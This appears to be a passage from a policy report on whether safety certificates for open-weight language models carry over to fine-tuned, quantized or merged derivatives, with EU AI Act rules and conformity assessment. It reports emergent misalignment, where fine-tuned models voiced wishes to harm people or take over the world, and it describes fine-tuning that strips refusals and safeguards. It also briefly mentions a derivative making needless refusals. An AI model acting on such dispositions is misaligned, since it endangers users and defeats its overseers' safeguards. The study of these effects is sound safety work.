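The damage described so far is mostly a change in how often a model refuses. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then included statements about being willing to harm people and wanting to take over the world. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code in the training data as material for a security course.

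In a larger test, reported in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, then asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentence openings. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". The version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and shooting them.

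Only two of the twelve models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed the effect under both random seeds, and each has over 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it under only one seed, much as Choi and colleagues' results varied between runs.

Other training data has produced the effect more readily, including in smaller models. Recent figures vary widely:

- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of responses from models with narrow fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports material respectively.
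- *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent among coherent answers after training on unusual but non-malicious preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological.
- In the original GPT-4o study, the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

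Most of the experimenters chose their data to provoke the effect, and they used different models, questions and definitions, so their results do not estimate the risk in an ordinary derivative. But the results do undermine the idea that a small enough change must be safe. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that a single rank-1 adapter can be enough to produce the effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers, about 0.05 per cent as many as the matrix.

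A derivative could match its base on a standard refusal test and still be less aligned, so a certifier could easily miss the problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. The kind of misalignment can also vary with the training data. Training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control or violate privacy, while training on bad advice tends to produce harmful recommendations, so a test for one may not detect the other.

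Researchers still disagree about the cause. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning activates a "persona" that the base model had already learned, perhaps from the many characters in its training text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which blocking the relevant internal activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. If this is right, a base model can legitimately pass its tests and still contain a disposition that appears only after further training.

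Modifiers can often avoid the effect by stopping training earlier. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw it with insecure code, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90 per cent of the improvement on the intended task. The effect was harder to contain with medical data, where stopping early prevented a spread to untruthful answers in 67 per cent of cases. There is no simple rule for how much training is safe, because in the Canadian experiments with harmless data the early stages were the worst.

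The firm in the hospital example might have trained its model on bad medical advice unintentionally. For instance, one of its transcripts might include a receptionist offering a caller with chest pain an appointment several days later. The laboratory's report covers only the base model, so it cannot show what the firm's model learned from that call.

### Testing the worst derivative

The developer of a base model can try to vouch for derivatives without assuming that they resemble the base, by making the most dangerous derivative it can and showing that it falls below some threshold of harm. If that derivative lacks a dangerous capability, milder ones should lack it too.

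OpenAI took this approach before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how capable the model was in biology and cybersecurity compared with existing models, and how much more capable a determined adversary could make it. The researchers assumed an adversary with good technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They produced a version that almost never refused requests, and others trained further for biology and for cybersecurity.

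OpenAI compared altered versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had placed below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access. In cybersecurity, it did not surpass o3 on any test, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached the High threshold in either field.

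Unlike tests of the base model as released, this evidence applies to derivatives that nobody has made yet. But how far it applies depends on how hard the testers tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were simple and that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. They also tested a near-final version, not the exact files OpenAI released. Their result is the most that one skilled team achieved in 2025, and a later team with better methods might achieve more. They relied mainly on further training, whereas *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case analysis that also covers merging, distillation, direct editing of the weights and several other kinds of change.

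OpenAI also relied partly on a comparison with other open models, several of which already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning is weak because each new release may add only a little to what is already available, while a series of releases gradually reaches a dangerous level.

The worst-case method cannot certify propensities. Even the worst derivative might fall short of a capability threshold, but the worst derivative for refusals is one that hardly ever refuses, and OpenAI's team made one without much loss of ability. A laboratory that ran the same kind of study could tell the hospital that the volunteer's copy probably can't teach a novice to make a biological weapon, but not whether the copy would send a caller with chest pain to the emergency department.

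### Whether safety training can be made to last

Base developers could promise more if their safety training survived later changes. Researchers are developing tamper-resistant training to make safeguards difficult to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and considered only altered models that kept at least 90 per cent of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. All 21 could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74. In preliminary tests, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter.

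The defences mostly failed. The best of the five reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test even before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. Results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. One defence cut the harmfulness of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but every configuration in that experiment scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength version.

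Test results also depend on who does the testing. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. In tests by other researchers, the best result was several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data has worked better than adding defences after training, because a modifier then has to supply knowledge that the model never had. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that, in joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning. However, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining and saw no substantial effect on its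 biology scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the real-world effectiveness of such protections as a key gap in the evidence.

Filtering also helps with only one kind of safety claim. Casper and colleagues find that it can keep whole fields of technical knowledge out of a model, but does not durably protect against simpler tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes take more effort. That could deter an attacker, but a firm that weakens a safeguard by accident while training on its appointment calls may not notice the extra effort.

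## When a modified model counts as a new model

A certificate covers a specific model and lapses when that model is changed enough to count as a new one. Someone has to decide how much change to the weights is enough. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concede that there is no objective answer. A decision is still necessary because legal duties depend on it.

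Lawmakers and researchers have proposed five tests, alone or in combination, for deciding when a modified model counts as new. It might count if its file differs from the original's, the modifier used a lot of computing power to change it, it behaves differently, it serves a new purpose, or the people who assessed the original did not foresee the change.

Most of these tests were designed for a product that changes over time, such as a machine that its owner rebuilds. But the laboratory's model, the firm's version and the volunteer's copy all remain available at the same time. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the EU AI Act deals with high-risk systems that change over time but has no test of its own for whether two coexisting systems are the same.

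### Same file

The strictest test counts any changed file as a new model. It needs no judgement, because a computer can compare two files' fingerprints in minutes. The minimum claim for the hospital's copy uses this test.

Treating every file with a new fingerprint as a new model can be too strict. Saving the same weights in a different storage format changes the fingerprint but, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, can't change the model's behaviour. The rule can also be too lenient, because one file can behave differently in different set-ups, as Scale AI's Nemotron model did with thinking turned off. The main objection is the cost of testing. If every new file needs a full set of tests, few of the roughly 200 Qwen derivatives that appear each day will ever have a certificate.

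### Compute spent

The European Commission (2025) chose a much looser test in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Act gives duties to the provider of such a model but does not specify when someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

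The usual unit is the floating point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. A standard estimate for training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use more than 2.4 × 10^23. Suppose the firm fine-tunes this model on 1,000 appointment calls of 250 tokens each. One pass through those 250,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, some 20 million times less than the threshold. To reach it, the firm would need to train on five trillion tokens. Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only ten examples to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

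If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original model took to train, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this fallback is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the normal threshold, so a modifier who lacks the compute figure faces a stricter limit.

The European Commission set the threshold high because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. Such a modification would probably also involve a lot of new data, which matters for the provider's copyright duties. If the original model has systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably foresee how so large a change would alter that risk. The Commission made the threshold relative to the original's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes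 more compute, so a fixed figure would treat large and small models unequally. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. In its FAQ, the Commission adds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

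A modifier who crosses the threshold still has limited duties. They must document the modification, but not the whole model, and their copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data they added. If they release the result under a free and open-source licence and it has no systemic risk, they don't have to produce the technical documentation. A modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the Act's safety duties, including evaluating the model and reducing its risks. So for most open-weight derivatives, a modifier who became the provider would not have to test safety under these rules.

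The threshold also depends on who makes the change. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), it applies only to downstream modifiers, while any later changes by the original provider, including fine-tuning, count as part of the same model's life. If a downstream firm and the original laboratory each made an identical modification using half the original compute, only the firm would have a new model. This rule can settle who has to file documents, but it was not designed to help certifiers decide whether old test results still hold.

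### Behaviour changed

A more direct approach is to compare what the two models do. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways of measuring this.

The method they prefer starts with a capability profile, a list of scores for a model's abilities in four broad cognitive domains. The L1 distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores:

d = |difference 1| + |difference 2| + |difference 3| + |difference 4|

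Distances add up only when successive changes affect different abilities or move the same ability in the same direction. Suppose the base model scores 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 on four abilities, and the firm's version scores 4.0, 3.2, 3.0 and 3.1. The distance between them is 0 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.9. If someone else then modifies the firm's version and raises the last score by 0.2, the distance from the base becomes 1.1, the sum of the two steps. But if they instead lower the last score by 0.6, back to 2.5, the distance from the base falls to 0.3.

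The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a score called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probability agreement, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, each model picks one answer. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 questions right, with four options per question. If their answers were independent, both would be right 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so the expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they give the same answer to 90 questions, the score is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected from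 independent models. The models have the same accuracy, and might have the same capability profile, but they answer ten questions differently, and one of those might be about chest pain.

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. This captures more information but makes CAPA harder to use as a test of identity. Suppose that on every question a model gives the right answer a probability of 70 per cent and each of three wrong answers 10 per cent. Observed and expected agreement are then both 52 per cent, so the model scores 0 against an exact copy of itself. A certifier using this version would need to compare the derivative's score against the base model with the base model's score against itself.

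Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to CAPA because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, while CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. That dependence is useful for a narrow safety claim, because the hospital's certifier could write questions about urgent calls and check whether the firm's version and the volunteer's copy answer them similarly.

Neither method includes a threshold for calling a model new. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as mainly a policy decision, and they had no data on how many modified models each threshold would classify as new. Any threshold must allow for some difference in answers, because even the same model can answer the same question differently.

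Capability profiles also miss changes in propensity. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained not to refuse would have a profile close to the original's, but few people would want the two to share a safety certificate. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile to address this, but leave that to future work.

Measuring behaviour also takes a lot of work, and a certifier who tests a derivative thoroughly enough to decide whether it is new has already done much of the work of certifying it. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore consider indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of compute or data used, or the number of weights changed. They conclude that someone would first have to show by experiment, for each method of modification, that these indicators predict changes in behaviour. It also matters whether a modification adds or removes a skill, because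 removing one is much easier.

### Purpose changed and change foreseen

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment, must complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

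Under Article 25, a third party becomes the responsible provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then share information and give reasonable technical help, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. However, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the Act does not appear to require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done.

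The hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the model's purpose, without changing its weights. Suppose the hospital first uses the volunteer's copy to book appointments, then to decide which callers need emergency care. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and a certificate for booking would not cover it.

Certification can be more flexible if an assessor approves a range of changes in advance. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act allows this for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, if the changes stay within what the provider set out and assessed at the start. Medical device regulators have similar arrangements for planned changes.

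Such a range would be hard to specify for a language model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. A provider could more realistically plan a procedure, such as monthly retraining on new appointment calls followed by a fixed safety test. The certifier would approve the procedure, and each new model would still have to pass the test.

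These rules are also difficult to apply to open-weight models. CERRE points out that judging whether a modification is substantial requires an assessed original for comparison, and general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment. Even for assessed systems, looking at one product at a time can miss an important change. In CERRE's example, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to set ward alarm thresholds from those estimates. A planned update to the risk scores could make the alarms less reliable, although nobody has modified the alarm system.

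The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the postponement took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

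Official guidance is also incomplete. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and planned to add more guidelines, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In June, CERRE was still waiting for the guidelines on substantial modification, which it wants to include examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial.

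Until then, the closest precedent is the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. It treats a modification as substantial if it changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, if it creates a different hazard or a higher risk, and if the modified product then goes to users. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. This exemption suits a machine with a new guard rail better than a fine-tuned model, because it is much harder to know what fine-tuning has left unaffected.

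### Relying on another model's assessment

The EU has one rule that explicitly lets the assessment of one model reduce the work needed for another. It is in the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which applies to models with systemic risk. The experts who drafted it assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such duties.

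A signatory starts with a "safe reference model". This model must have gone on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and the results reported to the EU's AI Office. The signatory must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards, and must have no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that signatories know enough about their own models. For someone else's model, they need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights, so downloading an open-weight model may not be enough.

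Another model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause that harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences or small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
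- The signatory knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is materially higher.

The signatory must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. In return, it can skip some work, including the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk. If the reference model loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped.

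This is a more careful form of inheritance than copying a label from one page to another, and the six-month rule addresses a problem that most model cards leave out. But the benchmarks measure only capabilities. Changes in propensity count only if the signatory knows about them, and a modifier can easily miss emergent misalignment. An older model can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment.

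The rule offers little to the firm in the hospital example. The firm is very unlikely to be the provider of a model with systemic risk, and the risks the chapter specifies are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, not mishandled calls about chest pain. A private certifier could still use the same method by comparing the volunteer's copy with the firm's 16-bit version and replacing the capability benchmarks with a test of how the models handle urgent calls.

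### Adding a check on consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg accept the Commission's compute threshold but argue that it is not enough on its own, because even small amounts of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. They would combine it with consequence scanning, a structured review of what might go wrong and how serious it would be. A modifier would become the provider if they crossed the compute threshold or the review found a major new risk.

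They sort the results into three classes:

| Class | Typical example | Modifier's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insubstantial modification | Brief fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data | Does not become the provider |
| Substantial modification | Fine-tuning on hate speech, or altering weights to remove refusals | Becomes provider of the modified model |
| Entirely new model | Training from scratch, and usually distillation | Has the full duties of a provider |

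This approach is better than the compute threshold at identifying deliberately harmful changes, which may take very little computing power. It is less useful when the modifier has no reason to expect harm. For example, Sushi-Coder was meant for coding, and nothing about that purpose suggested the safety loss that Han and Takahashi measured. The modifier would also normally carry out the review, and would have an interest in finding nothing serious.

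Hacker and Holweg considered a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed that its risks had not materially changed. They preferred their own test because the stricter rule would considerably burden downstream firms, which may lack the technical or institutional capacity to test systematically. That is a good objection to a legal duty on everyone who fine-tunes a model, but it is weaker for certification because a modifier can choose not to seek it.

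### Five hard cases

The table applies the five tests to common changes to open-weight models. "Compute" refers to the one-third threshold. Unless stated otherwise, the answers assume that the deployer keeps the model's original purpose.

| Case | Same file? | New by compute? | New by behaviour? | New by purpose? | Foreseen? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantized copy | No | No | Needs testing | No | If the assessor covered that method |
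| Merge of two certified models | No | No | Needs testing against both | Yes, if the parents' purposes differ | Rarely |
| Separate adapter | Base yes, combination no | Almost never | Needs testing | Often | If the assessor covered that adapter |
| Chain of small changes | No | Usually not | Depends on the reference model | Possibly, by gradual drift | Single steps perhaps, the total rarely |
| Derivative made safer | No | Usually not | Yes, if the test covers safety | No | If the assessor approved the repair |

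Compute is the wrong measure of how much quantization changes a model, since quantization involves little or no training. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest compressing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measuring how much their capabilities change. If the change proved predictable, a regulator could set a limit on compression. For now, a certifier could test the common compressed versions along with the original and list their fingerprints on one certificate. Ferrario proposes that two systems count as the same if they have the same intended function, must meet the same requirements and meet them to the same degree. By that standard, the volunteer's copy is the same as the firm's version only if it handles calls about chest pain equally well, which nobody has checked.

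**A merge of two certified models.** Neither certificate covers the merged model, and merging two aligned models does not guarantee an aligned result. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging those two sets of weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always returns 0. People usually merge models that share an ancestor, which makes such a complete failure much less likely, but averaging the models' weights still does not average their behaviour. The compute test also needs a single original model for comparison, and a merge has at least two.

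A separate adapter can change a model's behavior without changing the base model's file, so a fingerprint check on that file alone would pass even though the certificate no longer covers what the user is running. The certificate needs to identify the base model, the adapter and the strength at which the software applies it. Attaching the same adapter to a newer version of the base model creates an untested combination, even if both files have their own certificates.

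Small changes can add up to a new model without any one of them crossing the threshold. Suppose a certifier treats a model as new when its L1 distance exceeds 0.5, and each of five modifiers moves it by 0.2 in the same direction. The model never counts as new if each modifier compares it with its immediate parent, even though it ends up 1.0 away from the original. If they all compare it with the original, it counts as new at the third step. The compute threshold has a similar weakness, since ten modifiers could each use a tenth of the original's compute without crossing it. For high-risk systems, CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to check whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. This is difficult with open-weight models because each modifier may know only about the previous step.

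Making a model safer can be a substantial modification, because the definition in Article 3(23) covers changes in either direction. Hacker and Holweg would generally treat a change as insubstantial if it reduced several risks and worsened only one, provided the reduced risks mattered most for the intended use. But a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another that matters to the user, such as Qwen3-1.7B-FC's needless refusals.

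A strict rule can also discourage repairs. If the firm corrects the way its model responds to chest pain, the corrected file loses the certificate while the faulty one keeps it. The certifier can reduce this problem by ending the certificate after any change to the weights, but deciding how much to retest based partly on the change's size, purpose and predictability. For the firm's repair, the certifier could run the original urgent calls on both versions, add some new ones in case the firm had trained on the old set, and check that the model still books ordinary appointments. If the faulty version failed the new calls, the certifier would have grounds to withdraw that version's certificate too.

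## What makes someone a certifier

The hospital could ask the volunteer, the firm, the laboratory, its own staff or an outside tester to check the volunteer's copy. Each might run the same 3,000 calls and get the same result, but most of their statements would not count as certificates, because that depends partly on the signer's relationship to the product.

### First, second and third parties

Most industries take their vocabulary for certification from ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which two international standards organisations publish jointly. Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, organisation, person or claim meets specified requirements.

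In a first-party assessment, the provider of a product assesses it. ISO/IEC also count a product's designers, owners, investors and promoters as first parties. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. The category depends more on who controls the assessor than on who employs them. A hired consultant's assessment is first-party if the provider controls the consultant's work, and second-party if the buyer does.

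A signed statement that a product meets the requirements is a declaration if it comes from a first party and a certification if it comes from a third party. ISO/IEC have no term for a second party's statement.

| Who signs | Relation to the volunteer's copy | Kind of statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteer | Made and published it | Declaration |
| Firm | Made the version the volunteer quantized | Probably a declaration |
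| Laboratory | Trained the base model | Probably a declaration |
| Hospital | Uses it | Second-party statement |
| Tester under the firm's control | Acts for the firm | Same as the firm's own |
| University group with no stake | None | Certification |

The laboratory is hard to classify. It might look like a third party, because it has no control over the volunteer and has never seen the copy. But it did most of the work that went into the copy, which arguably makes it one of the designers, and it gains if people believe models built on its base are safe.

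ISO/IEC counts consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users' interests. A health regulator's approval of the modified model might therefore not count as certification under ISO/IEC's definitions, although it could have far more legal force than a certification.

### From a test result to a certificate

Testing means determining a product's characteristics by a set procedure, such as running 3,000 urgent calls and counting the failures. Inspection means examining the product and deciding whether it conforms, which can involve professional judgement. A nurse who reads fifty transcripts and decides whether the advice was adequate is doing something close to an inspection.

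To certify the copy, someone must also review whether the evidence is sufficient, decide whether the copy meets the requirement, and issue a statement. Errors can occur at any of these steps, so a certificate can be wrong even if the test report is accurate. For example, the certifier might accept results from the firm's 16-bit version as evidence about the 4-bit copy.

ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. A certifier could verify that the copy passed 3,000 calls last March, but could only validate the claim that it will suit the hospital's telephone line next winter. Neither is a legal guarantee by itself, so a certifier's liability is a separate matter.

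Accreditation is a third party's formal demonstration that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in specific assessment activities, according to the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Gaia-X's *Accreditation*. A laboratory accredited to test pacemakers would therefore need separate accreditation to test language models. ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, has qualified assessors verify the technical skills of a certifier's staff. It also requires certifiers to be independent of the organisations they serve and to avoid or manage conflicts of interest.

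EU law reserves accreditation to national accreditation bodies, according to European Accreditation. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an accreditation body's authority can also come from contracts or market acceptance. In a country without a law like the EU's, a private body could in principle start accrediting AI testers if enough buyers trusted it.

### Certifying a product or an organisation

ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. It bars them from designing, making, distributing or maintaining the products they certify, and from advising the clients whose products they certify. The people who evaluate a product may not also decide whether to certify it.

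A certifier of AI models that followed these rules could not be the laboratory, the firm or the volunteer. The host would also have difficulty qualifying, because it distributes the file. So would a company that finds a model's weaknesses, helps repair them and then offers to certify the result. For example, Scale AI both trained and tested the hardened Nemotron models, so its figures are evidence from a supplier, however careful the tests were.

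Under ISO/IEC 42001, the certificate goes to an organisation rather than a model. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and records for its work with AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. An auditor might confirm that the organisation has a written procedure for testing each model before release, and that its staff follow it, without ever running a model.

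A firm with such a certificate could still set its pass mark too low, or miss the transcript in which a receptionist offered a caller with chest pain an appointment days later. The volunteer, who has no management system to certify, might publish a good file. The certificate may make it more likely that someone tests the firm's February model after retraining, but it is not evidence of how that model performed. If the firm put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" beside its download button, the statement could be true, but readers might think it referred to the model.

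### The European route to a CE mark

The EU has a well-established procedure for showing that products such as toys and machines meet its safety rules, and the AI Act extends it to high-risk AI systems. It has five steps:

1. Legislators set requirements. For high-risk AI, these cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies turn the requirements into technical standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers.
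3. The provider assesses the system itself or, where the law requires it, has a notified body do so. A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated for the task.
4. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.
5. National market surveillance authorities can check the system later and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. As Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, note, the provider must also keep collecting information about the system's performance and risks in use.

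The provider therefore attaches the CE mark, even when a notified body has examined the product. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, without a notified body. Biometric systems are the main exception, and AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products. If the hospital used the volunteer's copy to decide which callers need emergency care, it might have to sign the declaration itself, unless medical device law required a notified body.

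None of this applies to a general-purpose model itself. Article 43 covers high-risk AI systems, while the Act's duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter that requires no CE mark and gives notified bodies no role. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a product is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the system built on it are regulated separately. The model falls under Chapter V, and the system falls under Chapter III if it is high-risk. The two may have different providers with different duties.

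So no notified body certifies under the AI Act that a model is aligned. A notified body might examine a medical device that contains the volunteer's copy, but the certificate would cover the device for its intended purpose, not the file on its own. An ordinary appointment line is probably not high-risk under the Act. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that organisations could voluntarily adopt the Act's approach for other AI systems, but someone would still have to write a requirement about urgent calls.

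Even for high-risk systems, much of the procedure is unfinished. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 only the draft standard on quality management had completed public consultation. Six other main drafts, on subjects including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, had not started it. The standards bodies planned to publish the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote, and aimed to finish by the end of the year.

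The Commission announced the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, so a company could comply fully without anyone learning how a particular model answers a call about chest pain.

The shortage of standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until those rules apply, the Act does not oblige these providers to obtain a notified body's certificate. Outsiders also struggle to follow how the standards are drafted, because most working drafts are confidential. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards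 for AI*, 2026).

### Independent evaluators under the Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the nearest thing to a third-party check for general-purpose models with systemic risk. An "independent external" evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries or associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free of the developer's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

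The definition does not settle whether an ordinary fee creates financial dependence. Losing a client would be much harder for an evaluator that earns most of its income from a single developer than for one with fifty clients.

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have:

- significant expertise in the risk in question, and skill and experience in evaluating models;
- suitable information security; and
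- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if they need access to them.

The appendix does not require accreditation. The developer must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission. Without this rule, the developer could learn the questions and train the model to pass the tests.

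A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The second is when it has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

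The developer makes that decision even when it has found an evaluator. In ISO/IEC terms, the Code provides for third-party testing followed by a first-party decision, which is not certification.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

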